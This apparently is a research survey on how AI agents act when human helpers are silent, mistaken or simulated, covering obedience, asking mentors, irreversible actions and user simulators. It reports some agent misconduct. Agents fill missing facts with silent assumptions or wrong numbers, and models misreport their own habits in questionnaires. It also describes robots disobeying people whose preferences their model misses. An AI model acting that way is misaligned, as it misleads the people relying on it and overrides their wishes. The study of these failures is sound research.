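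Going ahead without an answer is best when the possible loss is small, and in the first row the agent had no reason to ask. In the last row, where the loss is 1,000, this judge's approval does not justify acting. A "yes" raises the probability of a good result from 0.60 to 0.93, but acting would still lose about 60 on average. If two such judges made their mistakes independently and both said yes, the probability would be 0.99 and acting would be barely worthwhile.

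The last row assumes that the judge errs as often when the stakes are high as when they are low. In the formula Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. A person who errs 10 percent of the time when 10 points are at stake would practically never approve a loss of 1,000, so a "yes" would be enough. The formula suits someone who is careless about small matters, but not someone who approves requests without reading them or doesn't understand what the action will do.

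The table also holds only if silence is equally likely whether the action is good or bad. Otherwise, silence is evidence about which it is, as it was for the office robot.

### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

A reply can also be unusable because it is wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them wrong. One robot always obeys. Another estimates what the person wants from all the orders so far and takes the action that best fits that estimate. The researchers define the second robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following the latest order.

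A robot with a correct model of the person provably never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The advantage is eventually larger with a person who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because that person's orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

The conclusion can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the model includes speed and energy use but not noise, and the person keeps ordering a slow, quiet route. The robot may interpret these orders as mistakes and take a fast, noisy route. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the one that always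 obeyed.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of people is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one, taken alone, as a sensible choice. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. The test raised the reward of robots whose models were missing features and didn't harm the others. The researchers conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better.

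In the paper, the person gives an order in every round, so it doesn't cover silence. But unlike a purely obedient robot, one that has learned from earlier orders has something to act on when no order comes. A designer could use the same test to decide whether to let the robot rely on what it has learned when nobody replies.

### Asking a mentor to avoid irreversible mistakes

An agent that learns by trial and error can't safely try an action that might do permanent damage. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which. It could ask a mentor to show what they would do in its place.

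In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) earlier studied whether such an agent can stay safe while asking ever less often. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether minus the agent's.

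Their first result is negative. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe as T grows. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove it, they divide the possible situations into many sections, so that learning the right action in one reveals nothing about the others. The agent never asks for help in most sections, so it has to guess there.

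Their second result is a guarantee. Both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero as T grows, under these assumptions:

- **Similar situations:** if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The possible loss in safety is at most proportional to the distance between the two. A 3.0 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, probably carry a similar risk of cancer.
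- **A learnable mentor:** the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.
- **Recognizing the unfamiliar:** the agent can measure how far its situation is from those in which it asked before.
- **An answer every time:** the mentor replies to each question before the agent has to act.

The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because the agent learns to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. The researchers recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest avoiding an application if no such mentor exists.

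The agent asks the mentor at random moments to learn which policy the mentor follows, and usually acts on its current guess at that policy. Before it acts, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action, and asks if it finds none. Learning the mentor's policy keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions change the situations they face later. It proves that such an agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero, even when some actions are irreversible.

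The agent may need a very long time to become self-sufficient. In the 2025 version of the guarantee on catastrophe, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million steps would lead to roughly 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. The agent may also have trouble recognizing unfamiliar situations, since the one in the CoinRun study rarely asked for help when it met a coin in an unfamiliar place.

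### If the mentor does not reply

The guarantee no longer holds when questions go unanswered. The agent asks many of its questions at random moments to learn the mentor's policy. If one of these gets no reply in a familiar situation, this mainly slows the agent's learning, because the situation's similarity to earlier ones limits the risk of acting alone. But the agent also asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar. No such limit applies there, so without a reply it has to guess, and a guess could be disastrous. Suppose it asks 1,000 questions in unfamiliar situations, gets no reply to 2 percent of them, and has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with each guess. Over those 20 guesses, its chance of causing at least one catastrophe is about 64 percent.

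If the agent can pause safely and the situation stays the same while it waits, it can keep asking until the mentor replies. Silence then delays the agent without making it less safe. If either condition fails, the agent needs something safe to do without an answer.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no mentor. In each round, it either follows a policy that works in familiar situations or does nothing. Doing nothing always yields a reward of 0, while following the policy yields at most 1 and can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Similar situations yield similar rewards, and the agent knows how unfamiliar each situation is.

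Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always tries its policy in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Many standard learning methods begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut's agent instead experiments only within a limited distance of what it knows, and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, its average loss per round compared with the best possible choices approaches zero.

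When the agent does nothing out of caution, it also learns nothing. If every situation is very different from those it knows, it has no safe way to find out whether its policy would work, and no method can guarantee good results. A mentor's answer would be most valuable in that case.

Stopping is therefore the best response to silence when mistakes are irreversible and inaction is safe. The parcel robot can safely stand in a corridor for an hour, but a surgical robot can't simply stop halfway through an operation. The designer of such a system has to provide a safe way to stop or make sure that a mentor is present before the operation begins.

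### Waiting and finding someone else

Waiting makes sense when an answer is likely to come soon and the agent loses little by waiting. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system for teams of AI agents in which an agent can suspend one action until another agent replies, while unrelated work continues. Before the agent starts to wait, the system checks that the other agent can reply without the result of the suspended action. Otherwise, each could wait for the other forever.

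The system can set a time limit on each wait. When the limit expires, the system keeps the question open and doesn't treat the missing result as accepted. It can pass the question to a supervisor, who may clarify it, give the work to another agent, or decide that the team no longer needs the answer.

A robot can also go and look for another helper. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) deals with robots that have no arms and need someone to press the lift buttons. Such a robot can wait by the lift for a passer-by, who can help with little effort, or fetch someone from an office, which may be quicker but interrupts that person.

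In the researchers' survey of 50 people, respondents wanted the robot to check the lift first 60 percent of the time in scenarios where someone might already be there. When the robot needed help with a coffee machine, they wanted it to check at the machine first 80 percent of the time. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17 percent would come from anywhere in the building. People disliked being fetched unnecessarily. If they found someone else already at the lift, 47 percent would help again within eight hours, compared with 69 percent if nobody was there.

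The robot therefore goes to the lift first and waits for a limited time. If nobody helps, it compares the offices. Leaving out some details, the expected cost of trying an office is

cost = travel + α · [asking + w · return + (1 − w) · retry] + (1 − α) · retry

where α is the probability that the occupant is in, and w is the probability that an occupant who is in agrees to help. The return cost covers the walk back with the helper, the chance that someone else is already at the lift, and the chance that the helper doesn't know what to do. The retry cost is that of looking elsewhere. Calculating it exactly would mean considering every order in which the robot could visit the remaining offices, so Rosenthal and Veloso use a fixed penalty.

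Suppose asking costs 2, a retry costs 15, 80 percent of occupants agree to help, and the walk back costs the same as the walk there. Trying an office one unit away has an expected cost of 13.2 if its occupant is there 30 percent of the time. Trying an office three units away has an expected cost of 11.2 if its occupant is there 90 percent of the time. The robot should therefore skip the nearer office and try the farther one.

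A time limit on waiting is useful because the longer no one passes, the more likely it is that few people are coming. Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance of a busy period, when someone passes every 2 minutes on average, and a 20 percent chance of a quiet one, when someone passes every 30 minutes. Its expected wait is 7.6 minutes. After 5 minutes with no passer-by, the chance of a busy period falls to 28 percent, and the expected further wait rises to 22 minutes. If fetching someone is as bad as waiting 10 minutes, the robot should wait at first, then go if no one has come.

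In simulation and on a real robot, this method finished tasks faster than waiting indefinitely and limited how many people it interrupted in their offices. It works because many people can press a lift button, but a coding agent that needs to know whether a shop's owner wants customers to combine two discounts may have nobody but the owner to ask.

### Carrying on with a stated assumption

An agent can sometimes continue without the answer and state what it assumed. This works best when the person will see the assumption before it matters and can easily correct the result. A draft travel plan that begins "assuming you have a car" meets both conditions. If the agent also books the hotels, the person may read the note too late.

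*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, for example when an instruction doesn't make clear which patient or flight it refers to. An agent passes if it asks for the missing detail, lists the options for the user to choose from, or explains that it can't proceed. It fails if it acts first and adds a warning afterwards.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an agent that fills in a missing value has made a decision for the user. It recommends that the agent name the missing field and describe what it will do once it has the value. If the agent can check something itself, it should try one clear check, then either proceed or pass the matter to a person. The paper also recommends that a fixed policy, not the model, determine which actions need approval, because a model can misjudge risk or be talked into treating a risky action as routine.

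Some assumptions come from misreading silence. If a system that reports power cuts doesn't respond, an agent may conclude there is no power cut. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes recording whether a lookup found a value, found nothing, failed, or returned outdated information, and never treating a failed lookup as a "no" or a zero. The same rule would stop an agent from recording an unanswered question about allergies as "no allergies".

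An agent can state its assumption openly and still be wrong. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) describes agents doing a series of sums in which later steps needed earlier results that were no longer in view. At one such step, a GPT-5.6 agent gave 3,090 without comment when the correct answer was 6,392. Claude agents acknowledged that a number was missing but carried on with an invalid substitute. Either error could spread to later steps. The Claude agents' admission would help a reader find the mistake, but a program that collected only the final number would miss the admission.

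### What current agents do

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, observed how language-model agents carry out everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or limiting a child's tablet use. They ran 18 models on 86 tasks, three times each. The agents could search the web, run code and put questions to a simulated user. Another language model then classified each agent's response to the first missing fact that could change the result:

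- It asks and waits for the reply.
- It gives an answer and asks at the same time.
- It goes on with an assumption that it states.
- It goes on with an assumption that it doesn't state.
- It leaves out the part that depends on the missing fact, without explaining why.

Across 14 of the models, agents stated their assumptions and went on without asking in 35.5 percent of the cases where a fact was missing, and responded in one of four other ways in the rest. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gap silently. Song and colleagues give the example of a user without a car who books accommodation based on a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumed they could drive.

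These figures are approximate, because the classifying model's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators in 84 percent of cases across all the behaviours in the study. The annotators also found the classification difficult, and pairs of them agreed 63 percent of the time on average.

A developer who wants to know how an agent handles missing information has to watch it work, because asking the models what they usually do is much less reliable. In a questionnaire, the models chose stated assumptions 62.1 percent of the time, compared with the 35.5 percent observed. They also reported asking questions both before and after their first answer 91.4 percent of the time, but did so in only 15.9 percent of cases.

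Instructions changed some of these habits more than others. When told to ask both before and after the first answer, Gemma 4 31B did so in 53 percent of cases and the smaller Gemma 4 12B in 62 percent, both up from 6 percent. When told to leave out whatever depended on a missing fact, the larger model did so in 12 percent of cases, up from 2 percent, and the smaller model's rate didn't change. An agent that has to stop when it lacks a fact may therefore need a control outside the model that blocks the action.

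The simulated user in this study was always available to reply, although it sometimes withheld details or left the decision to the agent. Asking and waiting was therefore safer than it would be with an absent user, because an agent without a time limit would wait forever.

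## Do simulated helpers behave like people?

Most of the recent experiments used a user simulator as the helper. If simulators fail in different ways from people, an agent could learn to handle problems that rarely occur with real helpers and remain unprepared for common ones. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare simulators with people directly and find large differences in behaviour. Fewer test whether those differences change which agent scores best.

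### The case for simulators

A simulator lets an experimenter change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Bao and colleagues could remove 40 percent of a user's sentences at random, which would be hard to do in a natural conversation with a person. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), which tests whether coding models ask about missing requirements, uses a simulator because it makes large, repeatable experiments much faster and easier to run. Its simulated users answer from a requirements document that people have checked. They also imitate types of user found in real coding sessions, such as one who keeps revising the requirements. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) says that simulators also reduce the need for private data from real users.

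Simulators are also cheap. In *PersonaCUABench*, which covers 3,330 runs by nine web-browsing agents, simulating the users and judging the results cost about $202, not counting the users' opening requests. Paying people $5 per run would have cost more than $16,000.

A simulator can be unrealistic in some respects and still help a developer choose between agents. If it raised every agent's score by ten points, for example, it would still show which agent was best. It misleads the developer when its errors help one agent more than the others.

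### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. They ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent of the time, and the researchers call this an "easy mode". The table compares people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

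| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person might start by saying only that they want to return something, while simulators tended to give a name, email address and order number in the first message, so the agent didn't need to ask for them. People were also more likely to use accusing language, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach. These comparisons are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns.

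To compare each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues calculate

similarity = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. GPT-4o scores 48 out of 100 for politeness. An overall index combines behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings that users gave the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, except within the GPT series. The researchers also tried instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study. Some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

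An average success rate can hide errors that cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 shop tasks from τ-bench at six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did the tasks with the same agent. The researchers measured

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |success with people at level i − success with the simulator at level i|

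where wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at level i.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. The simulated average was 50 percent, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each simulated success rate from 0 to 100 percent. These averages are close, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8 percent of conversations on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but in only 39.0 percent on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 percent.

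Chance explains part of the first difference. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent would probably have done better on some of the "impossible" tasks if it had tried again with the simulator. Chance is a poor explanation for the second difference, because the agent averaged 67.8 percent with the simulator over all the shop tasks. Repeating the tasks with the simulator should therefore have raised its result from 60 percent, not lowered it towards 39.

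The simulator represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They attributed 62 percent of the failures with people to the user alone and 24 percent to the agent alone. With the simulator, the figures were 40 and 49 percent. A developer who relied on the simulator would therefore put too little effort into handling users' mistakes and misunderstandings.

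Some simulators make tasks too hard. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded in 61 percent of τ²-bench conversations with people, but in only 40 percent when the small model Llama 3.1 8B played the user. Without the failures caused by the user or the test environment, the rates were 75 and 53 percent, so outright mistakes by the simulated user don't explain the gap. The choice of simulator also matters among stronger models. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0 to 75.9 percent.

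The people in the studies by Zhou and Seshadri were role-playing. They had volunteered to talk to the agent, and their instructions contained the facts it needed, so the results provide little evidence about busy or absent helpers. Each study also tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether simulators rank agents correctly.

### Answers that are not in the task

The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* often answered questions with details that nobody had given them. GPT-5.6-terra played 44 people, including retirees on small budgets and professionals working to a deadline. It received each task, requested it in the words of the person it was playing, and answered the agent's questions. Agents met 68.9 percent of requirements on average when they received the original instructions, but 44.1 percent when a simulated person made the request.

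Questions might have recovered some of this loss, but only about a quarter of the questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. The answers also caused problems, with 78 percent adding details that were not in the task and 9 percent conflicting with it. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest.

The 78 percent is not an error rate, because the simulator's instructions are to answer truthfully from the task and, when the task doesn't contain the answer, to say what the person it simulates plausibly would. Real people also have preferences that the author of a test never wrote down. But the scoring uses the original task, so an agent can lose points for respecting a preference that the simulator invented.

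In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated people answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent asked nothing and succeeded.

Comparing runs with and without questions is a poor way to measure the value of asking, because agents ask more often when a task is hard. In tasks such as booking or sending something, agents asked questions in 31 percent of runs if the original request also failed, and in 26 percent if it succeeded. Runs with questions would therefore score lower even if the questions did no harm. When the researchers compared runs of the same task, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. A similar problem affects the difference between 0.14 and 0.29, since a confusing task may cause both conflicting answers and failures.

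The researchers therefore repeated all the tasks with GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting.

| Request | Free to ask | Must ask |
|---|---|---|
| From a simulated person, all tasks | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Original instruction, finding information | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Original instruction, taking an action | 58.3% | 47.2% |

Requiring the agent to ask questions made no clear difference on the requests from simulated people. The largest change was in the last row, where five of 36 tasks went from success to failure and one went from failure to success. So few changes could be due to chance, but in the conversations for all five failures, the simulated user added a constraint that was not in the instruction, such as the wrong year or a wish to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed the added constraint and, as a result, never submitted anything.

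This experiment shows that asking this simulator questions can do harm. The result may not apply to people, because a person who asks for data usually knows which year they want.

### When simulators break their own rules

Simulated users also make plain mistakes. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), two annotators reviewed each conversation and found errors by the simulated user in 47 percent of airline conversations and 40 percent of shop conversations. These errors made the task impossible in 13 percent of airline conversations and 12 percent of shop conversations, so even a perfect agent would have scored only about 87 percent. In a newer set of telephone and internet support tasks, which restricted what the user could do, the simulated user made errors in 16 percent of conversations.

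*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) cites these rates as a reason to give the simulator a narrow job. Its simulated user holds a few hidden facts, answers direct questions about them and declines other questions. Reviewers found no violations of the simulated user's guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. This makes failures easier to attribute to the agents. In 29.5 percent of attempts, they finished without ever asking the user for a fact they needed. But the helper is more reliable because it does less, and it never goes silent or changes the subject as a person might.

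Errors by a simulated user can also make an agent look better than it is. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a success "illusory" if the simulated user broke at least one of its rules along the way. For example, a simulated customer might reveal an important fact before the agent asks for it, or drop a requirement as soon as the agent struggles. With five existing kinds of simulator, 48.1 to 60.6 percent of successes were illusory. The share was 33.6 percent with the researchers' own simulator, which keeps a list of the customer's unfinished goals and updates it before writing each message.

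"Illusory" is a strong word for these successes. A language model checked for 12 kinds of violation, some of them formatting errors, and a violation doesn't show that the agent would have failed without it. Better-behaved simulators also did not always lower the agent's score. With the largest model playing the user, replacing the standard simulator with ARGUS raised the agent's success rate on shop tasks from 50.4 to 64.4 percent and lowered it on airline tasks from 47.2 to 42.4 percent. On balance, simulator errors seem to have hurt the agent on shop tasks and helped it on airline tasks.

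A simulator's error rate can depend on the agent it is talking to, which is a more serious problem for comparing agents. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users 500 long sets of instructions. For instance, the user had to try to book Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, until one attempt succeeded. A script decided which attempts succeeded, so nearly every departure from the instructions was the simulator's error.

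One simulator, Qwen3 235B, followed its instructions in 62.8 percent of cases when the assistant reported only which task had succeeded or failed. It did so in 92.8 percent when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, because the simulator could use those replies as notes. Two equally capable agents could therefore get different scores because one writes fuller replies. This advantage disappeared when Teja and colleagues made the simulator keep its own record of what it had tried, which raised the figures to 96.0 and 94.2 percent.

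### Accidental errors and designed ones

An experimenter can't use a simulator's accidental errors as a test of unreliable help, because they occur at an unknown rate and at unknown moments. Shim and colleagues varied their four difficult customer behaviours separately and kept the necessary facts available, so they could attribute a drop in success to a particular behaviour. In the example about the year, the agent faced the same problem it would face with an honestly mistaken person, but an experimenter who thought the helper was cooperative would blame the agent or its question.

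Even when simulators are designed to be uncooperative, they often fail to hold back when they should. The most common fault Zheng and colleagues found was breaking a constraint on the user's behaviour, at a rate of 39.3 to 46.6 percent with existing simulators and 21.7 percent with theirs. Suppose a test calls for a helper who always withholds a fact, but the simulator reveals it in 40 percent of conversations. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time with the fact and 20 percent without it would score 48 percent instead of 20, so the test would greatly overstate how well the agent copes without help.

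An experimenter can catch both problems by having people read a sample of conversations from every condition and count how often the simulated helper behaved as intended. The readers would look for false or invented answers in the cooperative condition and for help it should not have given in the uncooperative one.

### Which simulators produce better assistants

Suh and colleagues judged simulators by how well the assistants trained with them served people. In their main comparison, the assistants differed only in the simulator used for training. All began as the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same training method and the same language models judging their conversations. The instructed simulator was only told to act like a user, while the other had learned from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations.

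The 283 participants each received one of three writing tasks at random, such as a blog post or a personal statement, and chose a topic from a list. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the one they preferred, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with the instructed simulator did no better than chance against the untrained model. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the one trained with the instructed simulator 57.3 percent of the time.

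When the instructed simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 20 points higher than the untrained model, a gain that people didn't notice. With the WildChat simulator as the user, the two trained assistants ranked in the correct order, but the weaker one still scored 12 points above the untrained model. Some of that gain may come from the judges rather than the simulator, because the language models used as judges had also rewarded the assistant in training.

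A larger simulator model helped only if the simulator learned from people. On 1,024 requests from real conversations, assistants trained with WildChat simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained model 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 percent of the time, respectively. With simulators instructed to play varied personalities, replacing a 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the rate only from 61.3 to 63.3 percent.

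This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, in which simulators trained to imitate people were among the least lifelike. One sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. They attribute the low success rates with these simulators to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex instructions. In an open conversation about writing, a simulator needs to sound like a person with a general aim, while a simulated customer also has to keep track of an order number and a list of conditions. A good simulator for one purpose may therefore be a poor one for the other.

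The study by Suh and colleagues is the best evidence here that the choice of simulator affects results with people. But it measures preferences between replies, not whether an agent gets a missing fact from a helper or copes when the helper doesn't answer.

### A study with real helpers

To settle the question, researchers would need helpers who have their own work to do. Rosenthal and colleagues' data from 78 offices show when such people are available, but not how well different kinds of agent work with them over many tasks. In a new study, agents would ask employees, while they do their normal work, for facts that the employees know from their jobs and the experimenter has already verified. The employees would be free to ignore these requests.

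The experimenter would assign tasks at random to five agents:

- one that cannot ask for help
- one trained only with cooperative simulated helpers
- one trained with a mixture of cooperative and unhelpful ones
- one that estimates each helper's reliability
- one that chooses questions by their value and checks replies for relevance

The same agents would then do the same tasks with simulators that have the same knowledge as the employees. The researchers would build these simulators from a different group's conversations, following Zhou and colleagues' advice to use separate people for improving and evaluating a simulator.

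The study would record how often people were silent, off-task or wrong, and whether these failures came in runs. Many simulated failures are independent of one another, whereas an employee in a meeting is likely to miss every request for an hour. An agent that retries immediately would therefore do well with the simulator but badly with the employee.

The main result would be whether the five agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators, and testing this would take a large study. The mixed training by Shim and colleagues raised success by about 8 percentage points in simulation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a similar rise with people, from 60 to 68 percent, a researcher would need about 560 conversations per agent, or 2,800 for all five, and more if each employee answered many requests. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* had about 120 per agent. Zhou and colleagues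 suggest a cheaper approach of comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain.

If methods ranked in the same order with simulated helpers as with people, researchers could keep using simulators to choose between them, even if the simulated scores were too high. But the agent that estimates helpers' reliability might well rank differently with people. It benefits when some helpers are consistently better than others, so a test in which one language model plays every helper could undervalue it.
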